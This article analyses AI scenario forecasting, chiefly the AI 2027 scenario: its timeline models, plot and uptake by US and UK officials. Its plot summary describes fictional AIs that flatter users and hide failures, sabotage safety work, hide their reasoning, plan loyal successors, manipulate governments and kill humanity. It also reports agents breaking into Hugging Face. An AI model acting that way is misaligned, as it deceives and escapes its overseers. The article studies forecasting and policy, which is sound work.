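# Scenario forecasts of advanced AI and their influence on policymakers

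## What is a scenario forecast, and how does it differ from a probability?

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its authors present as a plausible, or even the most likely, course of events. A probability estimate, the other common way to state a view of the future, gives only a number for how likely an event is. Military strategists began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and large companies followed. Since 2025, a new set of scenarios has described how soon advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive and who, if anyone, would control it. Some have reached senior officials, who have to make AI policy without knowing how the technology will develop.

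The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a race with China until late 2027, when OpenBrain's systems outperform people at every intellectual task. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures", and they give predictive accuracy as their goal.

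Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also publish numerical forecasts without a story. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland lists the dates by which each of them saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's date was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland to the start of 2035.

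A reader cannot learn from "a 50% chance by 2028" who builds the system, what governments do in the meantime, or which decision comes first. A scenario supplies these details but hides the spread of opinion behind it. Two people whose dates were three years apart put their names to the single storyline of *AI 2027*. Scenarios are also harder to revise than probabilities. Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing, but the events stayed in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that moving the arrival of advanced AI by a year or two would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

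Numerical forecasts also come with conditions. The forecasts in the group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. An official considering whether to slow development needs to know this, because the forecasts would no longer apply if she succeeded.

The AI scenarios share a few terms. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In the scenarios, it usually comes from AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. *AI 2027* measures how much this speeds up progress with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help, counting the time that experiments take. The multiplier covers only progress from better methods, which *AI 2027* estimates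 at about half of all AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power.

A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years. In *AI 2027* it takes about a year from the point where AI can do all of a company's coding, though the scenario describes a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible. The same group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* rates very fast takeoffs as less likely than before, because its model now accounts for the training needed before a software improvement takes effect. A tabletop exercise is a role-played simulation in which participants make decisions as a scenario unfolds. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of them.

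### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) reviews nine schemes for classifying scenarios and proposes a simpler one, based on whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches these questions to the usual names. Predictive scenarios are stories of what will probably happen, exploratory scenarios of what could happen, and normative scenarios of what should happen and how to get there.

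*AI 2027* is predictive because it asks readers to judge it by whether it comes true. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is exploratory. Its five scenarios differ in whether automated research speeds AI up or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the technology. Each has two endings. In "Plateau", a leading company stakes everything in 2027 on an enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints, AI stocks plunge, and by 2029 AI has become an ordinary and useful tool. In the second, the run succeeds, a rival publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, outsiders strip out its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The Centre does not ask policymakers to bet on either ending, but to test their plans against all ten and keep the parts that work in every one. Quoting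 the hacking story alone as the Centre's forecast would therefore be a misreading.

A normative scenario starts from a future that one wants to reach or avoid and works backwards to a sequence of events that might lead there, as the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes. The future can be far-fetched, such as world government or total disarmament, because the purpose is to see how far the present is from it.

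One document can mix kinds of scenario, as Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge. *AI 2027* has two endings, and its authors wrote the first by asking what seemed most plausible. For the second, they fixed the outcome in advance, with humans still in control, and looked for the most likely path to it from the same starting point. This is the method of a normative scenario, although they insist that the ending is not a recommendation. The two endings therefore do not have equal standing as forecasts.

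### Where scenario planning came from

The phrase "scenario forecast" departs from the method's original purpose. Herman Kahn and his associates developed scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Kahn wrote out alternative paths to nuclear war to persuade the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. He presented them as strictly hypothetical and attached no probabilities. Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* explains that a detailed story can force planners out of "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming the future will be like the present. It says the scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that even an unrealistic one can help a discussion.

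The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in business. In 1965 it introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and, in practice, assumed more of the same. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes what his team tried instead. At Shell's French company, they first combined the possible answers to two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four futures. Managers could not use them, and a set of four worldwide scenarios in 1971 fared no better. The team then studied the interests of each oil-producing country. Iran's reserves, for instance, would soon start to shrink relative to its output, so Iran would have reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. This gave managers something close to settled as well as something to worry about. Wack compares the part that was close to settled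 to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone can predict high water downstream a few days later.

When the oil crisis came in 1973, Shell's management had already thought about such an event, though not about when it would happen. This story comes mostly from people who worked at Shell, which is a reason for some caution. Wack ran the scenario team, and Wilkinson and Kupers, who wrote *Living in the Futures* (2013), are a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive. Even they report that top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the practice nearly closed at least three times. They insist that scenario planning was never really about prediction. Shell's planners avoided naming a favourite scenario, and they settled on presenting two after finding that managers given three tended to pick the middle one as a best guess.

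Practitioners have disagreed ever since about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. According to Millett, opponents argue that a number makes a plausible story look like a prediction and suggests a precision that nobody has. They add that the least likely scenario may be the one that most needs attention, and that teams can usually agree on which stories are plausible but seldom on how probable they are. Millett favours probabilities, at least for organisations comfortable with numbers. He argues that people told to treat all scenarios equally drift towards the ones they like, and that having to state a probability exposes their hidden assumptions. At the research institute Battelle, he used software to estimate probabilities systematically. Analysts listed up to 24 factors, gave each possible outcome of each factor a starting probability, and estimated how far each outcome would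 raise or lower the chances of the others. The program then ranked the combinations of outcomes by how often they came up. His evidence is his experience of more than 100 such projects, many for paying clients, and he offers no test of whether the resulting probabilities were accurate.

### Why a detailed story is unlikely even when its outcome is not

The rules of probability apply to a scenario offered as a prediction. Under the conjunction rule, a series of events can never be more probable than any one of them. Since P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and P(B given A) cannot exceed 1, each added event either lowers the scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged. Psychologists have found in experiments that people often break this rule.

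If a scenario has eight steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the first two both happen is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance falls to 41% for the first four steps and to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, for all eight. The whole scenario is therefore unlikely, even though each step is likely.

The words "given that the earlier ones have happened" matter. If each step had an 80% chance when considered alone, the chance of all eight could be anywhere from zero to 80%, reaching 80% only if they always occurred together. Critics who multiply such stand-alone probabilities to show that a scenario is absurd are assuming that the steps are independent, but in most scenarios one event helps cause the next.

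An outcome can be likely even when each story that leads to it is unlikely. Suppose the eight-step story, which has a 17% chance of coming true, ends in superintelligence before 2030. Suppose five other stories reach the same outcome, each with an 8% chance, and no two of the six can both come true. The outcome then has a probability of 17% plus 40%, or 57%. In the AXRP interview, Lifland defends the scenario's detail in a similar way. He and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely course on the large questions, then had to fill in particulars they thought improbable. He recalls giving about 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the story assigns to its AI systems, but any other specific set of goals would have been unlikely too.

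This is a fair defence, since refuting one detail does little to weaken the case for the general outcome. But by the same reasoning, the outcome's probability does not make the details likely, and an official who prepares for a particular theft in a particular month is preparing for something that will probably not happen. The other routes to the outcome also need their own argument, because in the example above, 40 of the 57 percentage points come from scenarios that nobody has written yet.

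Choosing the likeliest event at every turn does not produce a typical future. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the likeliest option will leave it out every time. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one shock is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so the uneventful story is more likely than not to be wrong. Lifland suspects that his group included too few strange events, but he recognizes that each one they add gives critics an improbable detail to point at.

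### The likeliest year and the middle year

Dates also cause confusion between an event's modal year and its median year. The modal year is the year in which the event is most likely to happen, and the median year is the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened. The two differ in the following example, which uses invented figures.

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
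|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 18% | 38% |
| 2029 | 14% | 52% |
| Later | 48% | 100% |

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in each later year, with the running total first passing 50% in 2029. The mode is then 2027 and the median is 2029. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also put the chance that the event comes later at 80%. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because the event could come soon but could also take decades. The long tail of late dates makes the median later but does not change the mode.

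*AI 2027* takes its title from a modal year, the single most likely one, and its authors' medians were later even on the day of publication. In November 2025 they added a note to the foreword to clarify this. When the group released a new model, reports in the Guardian, the Independent and other papers still compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median settings, as Lifland complains in the AI Futures Project post, and some implied that the authors had been confident of 2027 all along. He concedes that the group had not displayed its old medians prominently. The forecast slipped by about two and a half years from median to median, but the slip looks like more than three years if 2027 is compared with Kokotajlo's date of December 2030.

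## What does AI 2027 say, and how was it made?

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean researched the scenario with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their text in a livelier style. Vice President JD Vance later read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

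### The story up to October 2027

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but the agents often bungle the job, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents do better and sometimes save programmers days of work. Late in the year OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI industry, is building the world's largest data centres and decides to concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research. Its competitors are three to nine months behind.

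By early 2026 a system called Agent-1 has raised the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. China's leaders become alarmed and begin to nationalise AI research around one company, DeepCent, with a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so its spies also plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough chips can use to run a copy. In late 2026 AI starts to take jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

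In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which never stops training and triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to outside servers and survive there if it tried. In February Chinese spies steal its weights in under two hours. The US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

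Two breakthroughs in March produce Agent-3. One lets the model reason in streams of internal numbers, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese", instead of in written English. This improves its reasoning, but people can no longer read it. The other is a training loop called iterated distillation and amplification: OpenBrain spends extra computing power to get better answers out of a model, trains a new model to give answers of that quality using less computing power, and repeats. Agent-3 codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns.

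By June the speed-up is tenfold, and most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. By August the mood in the White House is as grim as it was during the worst part of the Cold War. Officials tighten export controls, wiretap OpenBrain's employees and ask the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres.

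Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy does AI research better than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Agent-3 had flattered its users and covered up failures, but Agent-4 schemes against the company and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The evidence against it is that its work on some safety tasks improves when random noise disrupts its processing, as though it had been using its intelligence to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover when it has no reason to have them.

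In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

### Two endings

In the race ending, which *AI 2027* follows to 2030, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but leave Agent-4's goals intact. In November Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose one purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins the committee's trust by being very useful. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to persuade anyone of anything, and its authors think the plot would hold even if Agent-5 lobbied only as well as a typical corporate lobbyist.

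In the scenario, officials with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours every day by the end of 2027. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States, and both countries hand their arms production to AI. In 2029 they sign a peace deal and replace their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons.

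In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies until the answers contradict each other, which gives them enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in readable English. It speeds up research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4.

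To protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five trailing AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. A series of increasingly capable Safer models reaches superintelligence in April 2028. That July the American AI strikes a bargain with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, and prosperity follows. The superintelligence obeys a small group of senior company and government figures, "giving them power over the fate of humanity", as *AI 2027* puts it in its summary. Things go well because the group mostly uses this power well.

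### How the group wrote it

Kokotajlo and his colleagues started from the present and kept asking, as they put it in *AI 2027*, "what would happen next". They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following one, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over. They added the slowdown branch afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The tabletop exercises informed the drafting and plot, and more than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts each in AI governance and technical AI work.

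Writing in sequence forces an author to explain how each state of affairs came out of the last one, but mistakes in one period carry over into later ones. The group trusted the approach mainly because Kokotajlo had already tried it. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*. The group credits him with predicting sweeping controls on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs, and acknowledges that he got many other things wrong.

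Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Alexander thinks they separate it from "cool story", and in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* he regrets that many readers missed them. The compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates chip production from supply-chain bottlenecks and counts it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor. It supports the prediction, in AI 2027's *Research*, that by 2027 companies will train AI with 1,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 and run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants. The security supplement backs the claim that no American project is on track to protect its models from a foreign state by 2027. The goals supplement surveys what an advanced AI might want and finds no consensus in the literature.

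The most famous chart in AI 2027's supplements supports the dates in the story but was not their source. The chart comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and plots the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. When a reader asked about it at launch, the AI Futures Project replied that the team had formed its views on timelines, and mostly finished writing, before METR published it.

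### Dating the superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, the system that Agent-3 represents in the story. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system does not need to decide which research is worth doing.

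The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. METR times skilled people on software tasks and checks which of these tasks AI can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic start from 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their estimates of a superhuman coder's horizon differ widely. Lifland's central estimate is ten years of human work, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer lies between one month and 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate is a month and a half.

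AI 2027 assumes that the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025 and about three and a half months since 2024, though the faster figure is based on few data points.

Ten working years of 2,000 hours each are 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, which takes a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months and end in spring 2031. Jurkovic's month and a half is about 250 working hours, or 1,000 times the starting value, which takes ten doublings and ends in December 2028. In the central case, simply extending the trend therefore puts the superhuman coder after 2027 for both forecasters.

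Two further assumptions bring the date forward. The first is that each doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one, to which Lifland gives a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. They point to the recent acceleration, and argue that for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. On this assumption Lifland's doublings finish after 37 months, in spring 2028, and Jurkovic's after 29, in August 2027. The assumption is very strong, because the doubling times can never add up to more than ten times the first, however many doublings there are. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, any time horizon, even an infinite one, arrives within 45 months, before the end of 2028.

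The other assumption is that AI will speed up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic also add about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models internally than they have released. They run the calculation many times with values drawn from their ranges. In April 2025, Lifland's median was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027.

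Lifland puts much more weight on the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks with numerical scores. The best AI system scored about 0.6 in early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic fit an S-shaped curve to past scores and expect a score of 1.5, roughly what they think the best human would average, in 2026. They then list the gaps that would remain between such a system and a superhuman coder, and estimate how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland estimates 18 months for handling longer tasks, six for working without automatic feedback, about seven for cost and speed, and smaller amounts for the rest, including five and a half months for unforeseen problems. His central estimates add up to about 42 months and Jurkovic's to about 33. The central estimates of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch add up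 to 75.

Much of this is guesswork, as Lifland acknowledges. He estimated the feedback gap by having OpenAI's o3-mini multiply several rough guesses, and kept the resulting range of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right. The simulation then shortens the total by assuming that AI speeds up research more and more as the gaps close. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug in this part of the code. For a speed-up rising from 1.1 to 8.5, the program gave 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. The error had moved the model's median by about nine months.

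The table gives the dates for a superhuman coder that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Basis of the forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | no forecast |
| Benchmark plus gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

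The last row includes each forecaster's adjustment for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than every median in that row. AI 2027 justifies this choice by noting that the models make 2027 one of the most likely single years for its arrival.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The dates after March 2027 come from a different calculation. For each step between milestones, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help, then adjusts for how much AI will have sped them up. The forecast dates below all assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so if it arrives later, they move later too.

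| Milestone | Date in the story | Forecast date (range) | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | assumed | 4 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027–March 2028) | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better at it than the best human | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027–2034) | 250 times |
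| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027–after 2100) | 2,000 times |

For example, the group thinks humans alone would take 19 years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one. The work would take nine months at a constant 25-fold speed-up and four weeks at 250-fold. If the speed-up grows exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds, the time needed is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln 10 years, or about 3.6 months. That is close to the four months this step takes in the forecast, from July to November.

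The result depends heavily on the 19-year estimate, for which the group gives an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. For the last step, to superintelligence, the central estimate is 95 years, with a range of 2.4 to a million years. A range that wide makes the central estimate almost uninformative. In the story, superintelligence arrives four months before the forecast's central date.

AI 2027 forecasts diminishing returns, so a 2,000-fold speed-up would not produce 2,000 years' worth of discoveries every year. If ordinary research would run out of improvements after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would run out in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off. The speed-up also applies only to methods, so a tenfold speed-up makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

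### Trends, models and invention

Some parts of AI 2027 deserve more trust than others. Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends trends. AI 2027 describes this part as "substantially more grounded" because it draws straight lines through data on computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. This part also contains most of the figures that readers can soon check, such as $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain in 2026 and a data-centre power demand of six gigawatts.

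AI 2027 describes AI models taking over AI research in 2027. In the scenario, the pace of progress from a fictional model called Agent-3 to superintelligence depends on estimates of how much AI would speed up research and how many years humans would need to make the same progress alone. Nobody had observed either, because no company had yet automated its research.

The political events in AI 2027, such as the October whistleblower and the committee's 6–4 split, come from the authors' judgment and from what players did in the tabletop exercises, not from a model. Two committee members changing their minds make the difference between extinction and prosperity, which is dramatic but doesn't show how likely either outcome is. The theft of Agent-2 is equally specific, with about 25 servers each leaking 4% of the weights. The authors later changed how the thieves get the encryption key. In the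 copy that the AI Futures Project posted to an online forum at launch, they use an insider's administrator rights, while on the website they exploit a hardware weakness. The plot is the same either way, which suggests that such details are there to show that a theft is feasible.

The disaster in AI 2027's race ending depends on a guess about AI design that the timelines and takeoff calculations do not test. Its authors guessed that neuralese would become worthwhile by April 2027, though when they wrote they knew of no leading company that used it in its best models. They offer other routes to the same result, such as AI that learns to hide messages in innocent-looking text. But they concede that if the systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, people will spot misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

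### What readers learned about the uncertainty

The April 2025 announcement of AI 2027 described its authors as "highly uncertain", and the foreword compares their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. According to a box at the end of 2026 in the scenario, the forecast becomes much less reliable from there. Another box, in October 2027, compares guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a far better chess player.

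These warnings mostly concern how events would unfold. On timing, the main text said that every forecaster considered 2027 one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive. The forecasters' median estimates, which were later, appeared only in the timelines supplement.

The group made its corrections in stages. In May 2025 Lifland revised both his models after criticism from Peter Johnson, mainly to account better for diminishing returns, and his medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030. In July the group added a line to the story saying that its updates had pushed the median back by a year and a half. The foreword's note distinguishing the most likely year from the "somewhat longer" medians is dated 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

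In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced a chart in the main text whose curve it had generated incorrectly, and added a disclaimer to the supplement that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgment. It also published a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), that puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group now expects less help from AI before that point. In a 2026 update, however, the group reported that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for full automation of coding from three years to one.

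## How did AI 2027 reach officials, and what did they do with it?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published AI 2027 on an open website, and less than seven weeks later the Vice President of the United States said that he had read it. In between, the *New York Times* helped to publicise it. Its columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast, *Interesting Times*, and the newspaper published an edited transcript on 15 May 2025. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, opens by asking how fast the AI revolution is happening and when Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, will be fully operational. The headline, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", made the scenario's most likely year sound like a settled date.

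A few days later, JD Vance was a guest on the same podcast. Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) places the conversation in Rome, where he was attending Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass. Vance mentions talking to the Pope that day, and the two met on 19 May, so he was probably speaking four days after the Kokotajlo transcript came out.

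*AI #117*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, quotes Vance telling Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance did not give the title, but Douthat had just had Kokotajlo on his podcast, and commentators have since taken the remark to mean AI 2027. Vance said he had not listened to the podcast, so that cannot have been how the scenario reached him, and he did not say who or what had brought it to his attention. The interview mattered because it got him to mention the scenario in public.

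Vance's other answers suggest he had not adopted AI 2027's view of the future. He called the pace of change "relatively slow". He did not expect AI to put truck drivers out of work, and thought they might instead sleep more, drive less on the highway and earn higher wages. In AI 2027, by contrast, AI is already taking jobs in late 2026 and superintelligence arrives a year later. Vance worried more about lonely teenagers growing attached to chatbots designed to hold their attention. He also feared a world without cybersecurity, in which no bank account is safe, and AI-driven trouble in space that could cripple communications. He mentioned the paper right after these two fears, so it may have contributed to them.

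### Vance's answer on a pause

Douthat then asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and asked whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China did not. He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Church would.

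Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised. He took Vance to be saying that the United States might pause if it had to and if China did the same, and he was willing to accept that as an "opening bid". American officials had treated new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so a Vice President who did not dismiss a pause at once was departing from the usual position. On this reading, AI 2027 had helped make it possible for top officials to discuss a pause.

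Vance's answer can also count as a failure for the scenario. In AI 2027, racing ahead kills everyone, yet one of its most powerful readers still gave the race with China as his reason for hesitating. The story may even have made that reason more persuasive. Its Oversight Committee faces the problem Vance described, because DeepCent is close behind, and a reader can come away thinking mainly about how close China is.

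Mowshowitz drew a different lesson from the plot, suggesting that a strong enough lead, like the one the United States has in the slowdown ending, might make a real pause possible. But a government that accepts this argument has to race now so that it can stop later, and until it stops, its policy looks the same as that of a government that never intends to.

Neither reading can show that AI 2027 changed Vance's mind. Douthat raised the pause, and his question already referred to the arms race "for the reasons you've described", so Vance had been making the argument about China before the pause came up. He could have given the same answer without reading anything by Kokotajlo. His answer does show that an advocate of a pause would have to offer him some way of knowing that China had stopped as well.

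### Read, cited, changed position, changed a law

Evidence that a scenario has influenced officials varies in strength. An official may have read the scenario, cited it in official business, or changed their position or a law because of it. The official's own word is enough to establish that they read it. Establishing that they changed position because of it requires evidence of their views before and after, and some reason to think the scenario caused the change rather than something else that happened in between.

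By his own account, Vance belongs at the bottom of this ladder. So does Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, who took notice when Kokotajlo's forecast slipped. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry and felt he had been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus had called AI 2027 a work of fiction from the start and was pleased to see the forecast in trouble, which may have colored his description. Even so, the episode shows that an official's attention can turn into hostility.

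On 22 January 2026, a British peer cited the scenario in a House of Lords exchange on the country's preparedness, which Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records. The peer, a member of the minister's own party, referred to the risks highlighted by "analyses such as AI 2027" and asked how the government was preparing the country and working with international partners. The minister had already listed more computing infrastructure, support for start-ups, and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of the most advanced systems. The peer used the scenario to introduce a general question and did not draw on anything in its plot.

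The same subject reached the Lords by other routes in two other debates that month. On 8 January, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He based the question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. He called the arrival of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026).

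Both men thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for its support. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing the group's call for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. The former Labour MP Luciana Berger, now in the Lords, was leading the campaign.

A group of this kind can get an argument from a scenario into a speech that never names the scenario. It can also make the same argument without drawing on the scenario, and a researcher counting speeches about superintelligence could not tell the two cases apart. The MI5 warning complicates this further, because Lord Fairfax could cite the head of a security service, who has more authority with ministers than a non-profit research group does.

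The Trump administration changed its position most clearly. In January 2025 Trump issued an order that effectively ended federal requirements for safety testing. By spring 2026 the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to offer its new model, Mythos, to about 120 companies instead of about 50, because it considered the model dangerously good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos. James Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the model had rattled Vance into acting.

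Vance had therefore read a story about dangerous AI in 2025 and still thought change would be fairly slow, then acted in 2026 after a company built something that alarmed him. His is only one case, and the story's influence is hard to separate from that of Mythos. In Rome he already feared losing cybersecurity, and AI 2027 describes AI systems that hack very well, so the story might have helped him see sooner what Mythos meant. That fear might equally have come from security briefings, and nobody has published evidence that would show where it came from.

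No case here reaches the top of the ladder. The closest is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed in 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security restrict access to a model, suspend a company's operations or order a complete shutdown during what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve the evidence. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its announcement also pointed to the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models.

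Nothing in the bill needs AI 2027 to explain it, although its subject is close to the scenario's. Its supporters include ControlAI and the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy organisation. So campaigners who had been talking to legislators about loss of control were ready to support a bill when an incident made one possible.

### The House hearing of 25 June 2025

AI 2027's influence on Congress is harder to judge, because members began to talk about its subject soon after it came out. On 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after publication, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, published that week in the newsletter Transformer, described the members' questions as showing an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Representative Dusty Johnson told the witnesses that their testimony had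 probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

Nobody mentions AI 2027 or Kokotajlo in the transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP's hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), although the timing suggests a link. The transcript does not include the witnesses' written statements or the answers they promised to send later, which may mention the scenario. Any claim that the scenario shaped the hearing would have to rest on what members said without naming it, and they gave another source for most of their remarks.

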